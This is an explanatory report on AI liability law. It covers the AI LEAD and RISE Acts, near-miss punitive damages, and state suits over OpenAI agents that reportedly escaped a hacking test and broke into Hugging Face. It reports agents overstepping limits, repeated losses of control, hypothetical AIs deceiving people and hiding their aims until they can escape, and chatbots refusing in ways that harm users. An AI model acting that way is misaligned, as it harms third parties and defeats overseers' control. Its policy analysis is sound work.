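The rules of evidence affect how willing a company is to fix a product during a lawsuit. In federal court, a claimant generally can't use a later fix to prove that the original design was defective. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability, so the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco may be able to tell jurors about its new safeguards. Suits under the AI LEAD Act would follow the federal rule, which gives companies less reason to delay a fix. Even under that rule, a claimant could bring up the fix if the company denied that a safer design had been feasible.

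### The cost of caution and the right to speak

Reason argued that the AI LEAD Act and Hawley's separate bill for federal testing of advanced models would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products, weakening America's lead in AI. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's list of thriving industries partly answers this argument, but neither side estimates how large the burden would be. The burden of the changes companies have made so far seems modest, since parental controls and age checks do not prevent anyone from training a better model.

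A more serious worry is that liability will make companies cautious in ways that can harm users. If a chatbot ends the conversation as soon as someone mentions suicide, its developer is less likely to face a suit like the Raines'. But some people who would have taken its advice to call a crisis line will close the app instead, and their families will probably never know they had grounds to sue. Liability makes a company pay for harmful conversations without rewarding it for helpful ones, so a jury would need to be careful not to assume that refusing is always the safer design.

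Opponents also object on free speech grounds. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* argued that creators should not have to fear liability for harmful behavior by a tiny fraction of their audience. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, replied that it is repugnant to suppose a minor has a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator". Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out that the First Amendment does not protect all speech. Some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves.

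Bergman's reply works well for chatbots that sexualize children, one of Garcia's complaints, but less well for the Habib case, in which Bergman is also one of the lawyers. Mathias's conversations reportedly turned dark after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, and a publisher would almost certainly not be liable for a gloomy book about Stoicism. The family's best answer is that a book cannot detect that its reader is 15 and thinking about suicide. That makes their case about how the product responded to Mathias rather than whether anyone may publish the ideas.

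The March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube suggests that the First Amendment may not shield social media platforms from claims about their design. Reason had treated it as settled that the amendment protects them from a duty of care over what their algorithms show people. Results vary by state. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a federal court in New York dismissed claims over a platform's allegedly addictive design because state law required a physical injury. The AI LEAD Act would remove that obstacle for AI products by covering emotional distress.

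### Section 230 and immunity for developers

Many of the bill's supporters see it as a chance to avoid repeating what happened with social media. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, and for years courts used it to dismiss suits against platforms early. The platforms therefore avoided the two pressures that are supposed to improve a design, paying damages and handing over internal documents. Adam Billen of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, called shielding the platforms a "critical mistake" and noted that some of the same companies are now building advanced AI.

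Claimants eventually got around Section 230 by suing over how platforms worked instead of what users posted. In November 2025, a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defense and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reported that the companies could owe billions of dollars and have to change how children use their platforms. In August 2026, 30 years after Section 230 became law, Meta reached what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark settlement with state attorneys general.

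The comparison with AI is imperfect because Section 230 covers content that somebody else provides, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. AI developers probably do not have this protection now, so the comparison is most useful as a warning against giving them a new one. The AI LEAD Act would not stop a later Congress from granting it.

ARI and the Institute for Family Studies led a letter to the Senate in early 2026 that made this point. MacKenzie reports in *On Section 230 Anniversary, Coalition Warns Against AI Law Preemption* that 28 organizations signed, including Encode, Fairplay and Issue One, which had all endorsed the AI LEAD Act. They urged senators to reject proposals to broadly preempt state AI laws, and warned that giving AI companies immunity like Section 230's would repeat the mistake "at a far larger scale".

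The letter does not show that its signatories oppose the RISE Act. Its announcement does not mention that bill, which would displace far less state law, and ARI itself had called the bill constructive. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, called for the RISE Act to be voted down, and its call was aimed at federal immunity bills in particular.

Still, parts of the groups' reasoning would count against the RISE Act. The groups complained in their letter that Section 230 had let platforms escape responsibility for foreseeable harms, and the RISE Act's definition of an error covers foreseeable harm. The documents the Act requires are also a poor substitute for those that lawsuits uncover. A model card might list a product's known failures, but it would not include an email in which a manager refused to pay for the fix. But professionals could read the card before anyone got hurt, while a court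 might not see the email until years afterwards.

### Encode and the question of catastrophe

Encode's endorsement is the most interesting for people worried about catastrophic risk, because the group had co-sponsored California's SB 1047. Apart from the comparison with social media, Billen's argument was that the AI LEAD Act would extend to AI the standards that already apply to cars, toys and pharmaceuticals. He did not argue that it would prevent a catastrophe. Pharmaceuticals are an awkward example for anyone who sees liability as an alternative to licensing, because drug companies are subject to both.

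Encode may have had further reasons that Billen did not give. The bill's duties would apply to frontier models as well as companion chatbots, and its definition of design includes unexpected behaviors. Grieving parents had also won more attention from both parties than warnings about future systems had. A group that wants courts to hold developers responsible for AI-assisted cyberattacks might reasonably start by helping to establish that developers are responsible for harm caused by chatbots.

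None of the endorsers quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement mentioned catastrophe. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, came closest, saying that liability helps ensure technology is safe for national security and democracy as well as for children. The Social Media Victims Law Center spoke of a "clear and present danger" to American kids.

A year later, some of the lawsuits had moved closer to the concerns of the AI safety movement. The state attorneys general cited OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in alongside the harm to children, and Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups, including the child-safety group Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations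 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies are building systems they do not understand and cannot control, and quotes their executives on the chance of disaster.

The four groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are not asking for damages, which California's unfair competition law would not let them collect anyway. The families in San Francisco are relying on the cost of past injuries to make companies more careful, but the groups do not think any company can make its next model safe enough. If the groups won, a judge would have to decide when development could resume, which is close to the power that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to give a licensing body in 2023.

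## Whether the threat of lawsuits can prevent a catastrophe

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a financial reason to prevent harms it could pay for, such as a death for which it would owe the family $5 million. The threat is weaker for a catastrophe, which might cost more than the company is worth or leave no working court to hear the case. Economists had identified this weakness by the 1980s.

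### When lawsuits work better than rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between lawsuits and safety regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for all the harm they cause, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Lawsuits leave the choice of precautions to AI companies, which is an advantage because the companies know more about their models than officials do. But companies can miss what their own models are doing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED.

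Limits on what companies can pay weaken the threat of lawsuits, at least for the worst harms. OpenAI could probably compensate every family now suing it in San Francisco, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Another argument for regulation is that a company might escape being sued. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model they used. For ordinary injuries, courts could in theory correct for this by raising damages. If only one victim in four sues, quadrupling the damages restores the company's incentive to be careful, but only if the company can pay four times the harm.

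Lawsuits usually cost less to run than licensing, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a licensing body has to examine every model. The saving is probably small for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator would have few applications to read.

Shavell's conditions therefore support lawsuits for most injuries caused by chatbots and regulation for catastrophes, except that officials may not know what to require. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that society generally does best to use both.

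### What a bankrupt company doesn't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might award. People and firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they might do tend to take too little care, because they ignore the part of the harm they couldn't pay for (Shavell, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986).

Suppose a company worth $50 billion wants to release a model that has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. Society's expected loss from the release is $100 million. The company can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500,000.

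A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $50 million to society. If it cost $20 million, the company should buy it, but it would refuse because the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by just $250,000. A company worth $1 trillion would also refuse, because its expected loss would fall by only $5 million, from $10 million.

Making the company strictly liable doesn't change this, since the calculation already assumes that it loses every lawsuit. Its executives may care about more than money, and they would also die in a human extinction, but they wouldn't count the other eight billion deaths as a cost to the company.

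In 2024, Anthropic told California lawmakers that it preferred deterring companies by holding them responsible for "actual catastrophes" to enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, answered that this approach could not deter the worst outcomes, because nobody can sue over human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

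### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who had wanted strict liability in SB 1047, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He would have courts treat training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that companies would be liable for the harm it causes even if they had been careful. When a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken.

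In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. A company could pay for these injuries. But the system deceived people when neither its developer nor the drug company wanted it to, and a more capable system might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

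In the invented case above, the company ignores $99.5 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same conduct has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a near miss. A punitive award of $9.95 billion per near miss would add the ignored $99.5 million to the company's expected liability, and a company worth $50 billion could afford the award. It would then buy the $20 million safeguard, provided the safeguard also halved the chance of a near miss.

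The calculation depends heavily on how common near misses are. The table keeps the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and leaves out ordinary compensation.

| Chance of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive award needed | Award the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $9.95 billion | $99.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $99.5 billion | $50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $995 billion | $5 million |

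In the lower two rows, the award would exceed the company's $50 billion, so the company would again be judgment-proof. Weil makes the same point with a rule of thumb that if there are 1,000 warning events per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss.

Companies might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the company could spend $20 million on a monitor that catches only clumsy failures, which halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. The company would buy it to save almost $50 million in expected punitive damages. Weil anticipated this problem. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he would concentrate punitive damages on the kinds of accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. A jury would have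 to judge which accidents those are.

### Would courts award the money?

Weil acknowledges that punitive damages require malice or recklessness under current law. A developer that took every standard precaution would probably owe none, even if those precautions were plainly inadequate for what it was building.

The Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of 145 times the compensatory damages and wrote that few awards beyond a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. If a near miss did $20 million of damage, Weil's $9.95 billion award would be almost 500 times that. At nine times the compensatory damages, the jury could award $180 million. A 1-in-100 chance of paying that amount has an expected cost of $1.8 million, less than 2% of the expected cost that Weil's award is meant to impose.

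Weil's most helpful precedent is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court let stand a punitive award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm it considered in *TXO* was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would not be plaintiffs in the lawsuit.

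A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty, payable to the government and calculated from the risk. That would avoid the case law on punitive damages, though the penalty would still have to comply with the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines.

Jurors would also have to estimate the risk. Weil expects each side to bring experts. In the invented case, an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000 would recommend an award of $99.5 million instead of $9.95 billion. Weil thinks their errors matter little as long as juries err equally in both directions. But bankruptcy limits what a company pays when an award is too high, without making up for awards that are too low. If the right award is $40 billion and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $70 billion, a company worth $50 billion pays $30 billion on average.

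The victims would have to show that the model caused their injuries, and then that the same conduct could have led to something much worse. If an agent broke into one company's servers, for example, it may be unclear whether the break-in showed that the agent might have shut down a power grid or only that someone had built a poor test environment. Weil thinks that the way a system failed can reveal what its developer should have known, but he warns against reading too much into a single accident.

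Some contributions to risk are too indirect to support a lawsuit. Weil suggests that Meta's release of its Llama 3.1 model may have helped rivals catch up and pushed the leading companies to hurry. If one of those companies then caused an accident, the victims couldn't plausibly sue Meta. People also couldn't sue over AI that spread political misinformation, though Weil doubts this risk is large.

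Insurance helps more with small companies than with large ones. Weil told Filan that the largest policies now cover around $10 billion. In the invented case, a startup worth $100 million would ignore all but $1,000 of the expected harm. If the law made it buy $10 billion of coverage, its insurer would expect to pay $100,000 and would have a reason to inspect the model before setting a premium. The same requirement would have no effect on a company that already had $50 billion to lose. Some states, including California and New York, don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so companies would often have to pay near-miss awards themselves.

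The most serious difficulty is that the warning events may not come. Weil points out that a situationally aware model with the goal of escaping human control might behave well until it could succeed. Near misses would then come mostly from less capable systems, and the most dangerous systems would cause few or none. Even frequent near misses couldn't produce enough damages to cover human extinction. At the $10 million per life that Filan cites from US regulators, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. If a company can pay at most $10 billion, Weil's rule would require eight million near misses for every extinction. With the $1 trillion limit in Weil's original paper, it would require 80,000.

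Some evidence suggests that warning events are common, at least for now. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Weil's remedy works only if a near miss injures someone who finds out and sues. A loss of control that stays inside the company, or that nobody traces to the company, leads to no punitive damages.

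Weil accepts that if warning events turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to fall back on licensing.

### Frazier's objections

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, wrote the 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers that urged Congress to act. He supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. He worried that differing state rules would burden small developers and that courts couldn't apply tort law sensibly while society was still forming its norms about AI.

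Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A licensing body has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, a question on which experts disagree sharply. Under liability, a court can wait for an injury and make the company pay for it, so no one has to settle beforehand whether AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks the technology is safe should expect liability to cost very little.

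This argument is strong for ordinary compensation but weaker for near-miss damages, because a jury can only set those by estimating a catastrophe that never happened. Experts would disagree at trial as they would before a regulator, and laypeople would have to resolve the disagreement. Frazier's doubts about courts are therefore most persuasive against the part of Weil's plan that deals with catastrophe.

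Weil responded to the concern about a patchwork of state rules by arguing that strict liability has no compliance requirements that could vary between states. In every state, a company facing it has to make its product safe enough to justify the cost of accidents. That is mostly right, but punitive damages vary. Nebraska doesn't allow them, and many other states cap them. Weil saw some merit in making the rules federal, partly because Congress could combine them with insurance and testing requirements. He objected to a moratorium that removed state liability without replacing it.

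They also disagreed about Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The user did nothing wrong and couldn't have detected the theft. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. The Rhode Island bill would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. Because some torts depend on intent, jurors could presume that the agent had whatever state of mind they would infer from the same conduct in a person.

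That would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, and probably make companies more careful about harms they can afford to pay for. This incentive would not extend to the $10 trillion loss, because the bill makes developers pay for injuries after they happen, and the company in the example couldn't pay for one that large.

### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that is separate from its product liability bill and covers only catastrophes. It would have states declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. Developers couldn't use as a defense that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design.

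The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also covers 100 unrelated deaths caused by one developer's models within 12 months, so a popular chatbot might reach the threshold without any single disaster.

The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, although the number is in brackets for each legislature to set. It exempts universities, as well as businesses that only use or resell a model. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified copies.

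*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when a few companies hold the evidence. "Can't" is too strong, because victims who sue have a right to demand documents, but proof is still hard, and removing that obstacle could matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, for an expected cost of $20 million. If victims have only a 1-in-4 chance of proving fault, a company worth $50 billion expects to pay $5 million. Under the model bill, it would expect to pay the full $20 million.

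The bill does much less to prevent disasters too large for a company to pay for. It has no punitive damages and no insurance requirement, so the company in the $10 trillion example would still expect to lose only $0.5 million. It also mostly doesn't cover near misses. An accident that killed 20 people and could easily have killed a million would fall below the bill's death threshold, and the families would have to rely on other laws.

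Its treatment of infrastructure comes closest to Weil's proposal. Attorneys general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when a model significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. A brief power grid failure might therefore bring a penalty that reflected how much worse the failure could have been.

The AI LEAD Act covers many more injuries but is weaker against catastrophes. Its strict liability still requires a defect. The bill doesn't mention punitive damages, and it offers injured people "damages, restitution, or other compensation", which suggests that the aim is to compensate victims, not to charge companies for the risks they create. The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and because the bill sets no amount, a court might consider the wider danger when setting them.

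The AI LEAD Act addresses the judgment-proof problem only through its rule that a deployer may have to pay in place of an insolvent developer. A catastrophe would probably bankrupt the deployer too, though the rule might still steer large customers away from developers with few assets. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts those customers, which removes this incentive.

A state could adopt both Weil's proposal and the institute's bill without waiting for Congress. If the AI LEAD Act later passed, it would leave them in place as stronger state protections, although the constitutional limits on punitive damages would still apply.

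### Applying the two Senate bills to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had told the agents that attacked Hugging Face to hack targets inside a test, but had not told them to leave the test or attack another company. According to California's complaint, hundreds of agents acted together for about two and a half days, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that it puts in its public products. Nobody died, and the harm fell mainly on one company, but Weil would want a court to treat this kind of accident as a warning.

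The RISE Act covers only professional use, so Hugging Face would keep whatever claims it has under state law. Those claims may be reasonably good, because the intrusion resembles the escaped computer worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined in 2024, and they thought a court could plausibly find the developer negligent in that scenario. But if Hugging Face lost mainly money and staff time, negligence law may not let it recover all of its losses.

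The AI LEAD Act is easier to apply to the intrusion, though still not easy. The Senate text defines a developer as someone who makes an AI system for others or for "the person's own personal or commercial use", so OpenAI would count as the developer even of a model it used only internally. Because the bill is retroactive, the date of the intrusion would not matter.

The text causes the most trouble for strict liability. The product must have been defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI was still testing these models. A lawyer might argue that OpenAI distributed a model when it copied it onto many servers, but in ordinary product law distribution means supplying a product to someone else. On the more natural reading, a developer is strictly liable only for the models it releases.

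A claim of careless design has a better chance, because the bill's definition of design includes testing. Someone harmed by the intrusion could argue that OpenAI had tested its agents carelessly. They would also have to prove that a safer design was available, again "at the time of sale or distribution". If there was no sale, a court could decide that nobody can meet this requirement, or that it doesn't apply to unreleased models. The wording allows either reading, but the second seems more sensible, since otherwise a company could avoid the claim by not releasing its most dangerous models.

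The best ground for a suit may be breach of an express warranty, since this part of the bill mentions neither a sale nor a customer who relied on the promise. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If a court treated that assurance as a warranty about the models, OpenAI could be liable for breaching it. OpenAI would reply that it was describing its procedures, not a product.

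Even then, Hugging Face apparently couldn't sue, because on the most natural reading section 301 gives companies no right to do so. An attorney general could sue over the intrusion, but the compensation clause covers payments to individuals, so Hugging Face might be paid only if a court ordered it as "other relief".

An attorney general also couldn't use the bill to stop a dangerous test in advance. Courts could issue an injunction for a violation of section 101, but a developer violates that section only when its product harms someone. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers training as well as release, so it avoids the problem with unsold models. But Hugging Face's servers probably don't count as critical infrastructure, and there is no public evidence that the damage came near $1 billion.

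### California's suit against OpenAI

The intrusion prompted new bills in Congress, but state officials acted without waiting for a new statute. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16.

Florida had filed a broader suit over ChatGPT in June, before the intrusion. That suit's ten counts included two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Bonta compared AI to cars and toys at his press conference, as Hawley had, but his suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, and makes no product liability claim.

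A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as a road or a river. Bonta argues that careless testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. A nuisance claim avoids most of the difficulties in the AI LEAD Act. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI sold the models or that they were defective, and it can ask a judge to end a danger before it has injured many people. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

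*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) says the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and "other equitable relief" instead.

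The penalties alone might not worry OpenAI. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would be at most $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 losses of control once. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled about safety. An order to change how it tests models could cost OpenAI much more, and unlike a damages award, it doesn't depend on whether the company could pay for a catastrophe.

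OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. OpenAI can fairly complain about whom Bonta chose to sue, but the fact that other labs have the same problem is a poor defense to nuisance. If anything, it supports the claim that the danger was foreseeable.

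It is hard to predict whether courts will extend nuisance law this far. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes built before 1951, because they had promoted it while knowing of the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the pills after selling them. OpenAI can't easily make that argument about models on its own servers. It has a better argument that too few people were affected, since the state has to connect a few intrusions to a threat against the public at large.

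If Bonta wins, a judge will have to decide what safe testing requires, with less expertise than a specialized regulator would have. The case could at least give the government more information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the suit survives OpenAI's first attempts to dismiss it, the state can demand internal records and question employees under oath about the other losses of control.

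## Bills that join liability to government power over model releases

Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act has become law, and both will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their lead sponsors, Cynthia Lummis and Dick Durbin, did not run for re-election in 2026 and will leave the Senate on the same day. Other members of Congress have since proposed liability rules for AI, and several of these members also want the government to test models or have the power to block their release.

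### What became of the two bills

The RISE Act attracted little support. AIP listed no cosponsors in April 2026, ten months after Lummis introduced it, and by July the Senate had only referred it to the Commerce Committee. LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB2081* showed no companion bill in the House in August 2025. Unless another senator takes it up, the bill will probably die when Lummis leaves the Senate.

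The AI LEAD Act did slightly better. Senate records show that Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, became cosponsors on March 18, 2026, and a June tally of supporters of Durbin and Hawley's bill included a second Republican. But by then the Senate had taken no action on the bill since referring it to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

Bills don't carry over from one Congress to the next, so a senator who wants either bill must reintroduce it and start over in committee. Hawley, Welch and King are obvious candidates to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act, since their terms all run well past January. Losing Durbin will still hurt its chances, because he is the most senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee.

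In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes liability provisions that closely match the AI LEAD Act's, including the exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law, while the AI LEAD Act would leave Section 230 unchanged.

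Her draft would make developers of advanced AI take part in federal evaluations too, an idea Hawley had put in a separate bill.

### Hawley's testing bill

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The Congressional Record for that day lists it directly after the AI LEAD Act. S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee, so different senators would consider the two bills Hawley backed.

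The testing bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program that tests the most powerful models for dangerous behavior, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control and attacks on infrastructure. It would also study whether AI could become superintelligent and recommend ways to prevent or manage that, including nationalization.

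Reason describes this as testing and approval before deployment, and quotes Dean Ball calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That may be too strong. The fine is for developers that don't comply with the program, and complying apparently means taking part and supplying information, with no minimum score for the model. A developer that cooperated fully and got alarming results could probably still release its model.

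In practice, the department might be able to delay a release by continuing to ask for information. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) notes that the bill provides no new funding, so a slow review could delay a model even if nobody wanted to block it. The bill is therefore close to licensing, but Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 outline went further by requiring a license.

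The minimum fine of $1 million a day would total $365 million for a year of non-compliance. A company that expected a new model to earn $10 million a day would still make more money by skipping the tests and paying the fine, unless the fine rose or a court ordered it to stop. A small startup could not afford the fine, so it would have to run the tests.

Hawley's two bills would strengthen each other if Congress passed both. If a developer skipped the federal tests and its model then attacked a power grid, injured people could use the AI LEAD Act's rule on breaches of safety law to argue that skipping the tests was enough to make the model defective. A developer that took part in the testing would have some evidence in its favor, but the results could also show that it knew of the danger. Completing the program would not give it immunity, whereas the RISE Act would give immunity to developers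 that meet its conditions.

Blackburn became a cosponsor of the testing bill in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News said her position as chair of a Commerce Committee subcommittee might be enough to get the bill considered, but that opposition from AI companies could still stop it.

### The September 2026 hearing

By the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration was presenting liability as a reason not to regulate. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, both thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. At the White House on September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

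The next day, Hawley held a hearing of the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs to argue for new legislation. The hearing was about the national security risk from "rogue" agents, after AI companies had disclosed several break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Sam Altman declined to attend, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI said its invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

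Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that under existing law, state courts could adapt old tort principles to AI and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. He said criminal law was more limited, because hacking statutes often require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind. He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

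Ohm's two positions are more compatible than they may seem. State courts can already hear claims that a company tested its agents carelessly, but victims have no remedy if the company was careful, and a judge might hesitate to create strict liability for a whole industry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Gabriel Weil warned of a similar gap, in which agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

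Several Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said the country had to stay competitive, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said she didn't want it to fall behind. This concern is reasonable for liability as well as regulation, because OpenAI is much easier to sue than a Chinese developer with no American assets. But an American company's liability costs would depend on how often its agents hurt people, so a company with safe agents would be at little disadvantage.

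Democrats mostly asked for mandatory standards and reviews. Blumenthal promoted the testing bill, and Andy Kim of New Jersey argued that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, recommended mandatory evaluations while companies are still developing and using models internally. OpenAI's agents escaped at this stage, which is also when the AI LEAD Act is hardest to apply.

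### Reckless agents and careful developers

Hawley announced a new proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on September 29 with a Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Murphy of Connecticut. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as introduced two days later. The bill concerns hacking, and would make developers liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

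Recklessness is a demanding standard. A jury might call OpenAI reckless if it saw the warning signs that California's complaint describes and carried on, but if it missed them, it was perhaps only careless. Stanciuc, however, describes the bill as making developers liable when they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence. The exact wording will therefore matter a great deal.

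Hawley and Murphy's bill is tougher on users than the AI LEAD Act is. Suppose a trucking company gives an agent broad access to the internet, sets no restrictions, and tells it to find out a rival's prices, and the agent breaks into the rival's servers. The company would probably escape liability under the AI LEAD Act, because it neither modified nor intentionally misused the agent. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, it could be liable for deploying the agent recklessly.

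Criminal penalties could also partly avoid the judgment-proof problem. An executive who might go to prison has a reason to be careful even if the company couldn't pay for a disaster. But prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, and it may be hard to show that any one executive was responsible for what an agent did.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) on October 7, according to her statement on Targeted News Service. The bill would make developers liable for harm their AI agents cause, even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties, such as the patients of a hospital that an agent attacks, never bought or used the product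 and may know nothing about how it works.

The AI LEAD Act's strict liability is narrower because it requires a defect and may not cover internal tests. If Trahan's final text requires neither a sale nor a defect, it would be much easier to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The liability standard could change what a developer pays by a factor of ten. Suppose its AI agents carry out 100 break-ins that each do $1 million of damage, and the developer was reckless in 10 cases, merely careless in 30 and careful in 60. If every victim could prove what happened, the developer would pay $10 million under a recklessness rule, $40 million under a negligence rule and $100 million under strict liability.

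| Proposal | Whom it affects | Harm covered | Role of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
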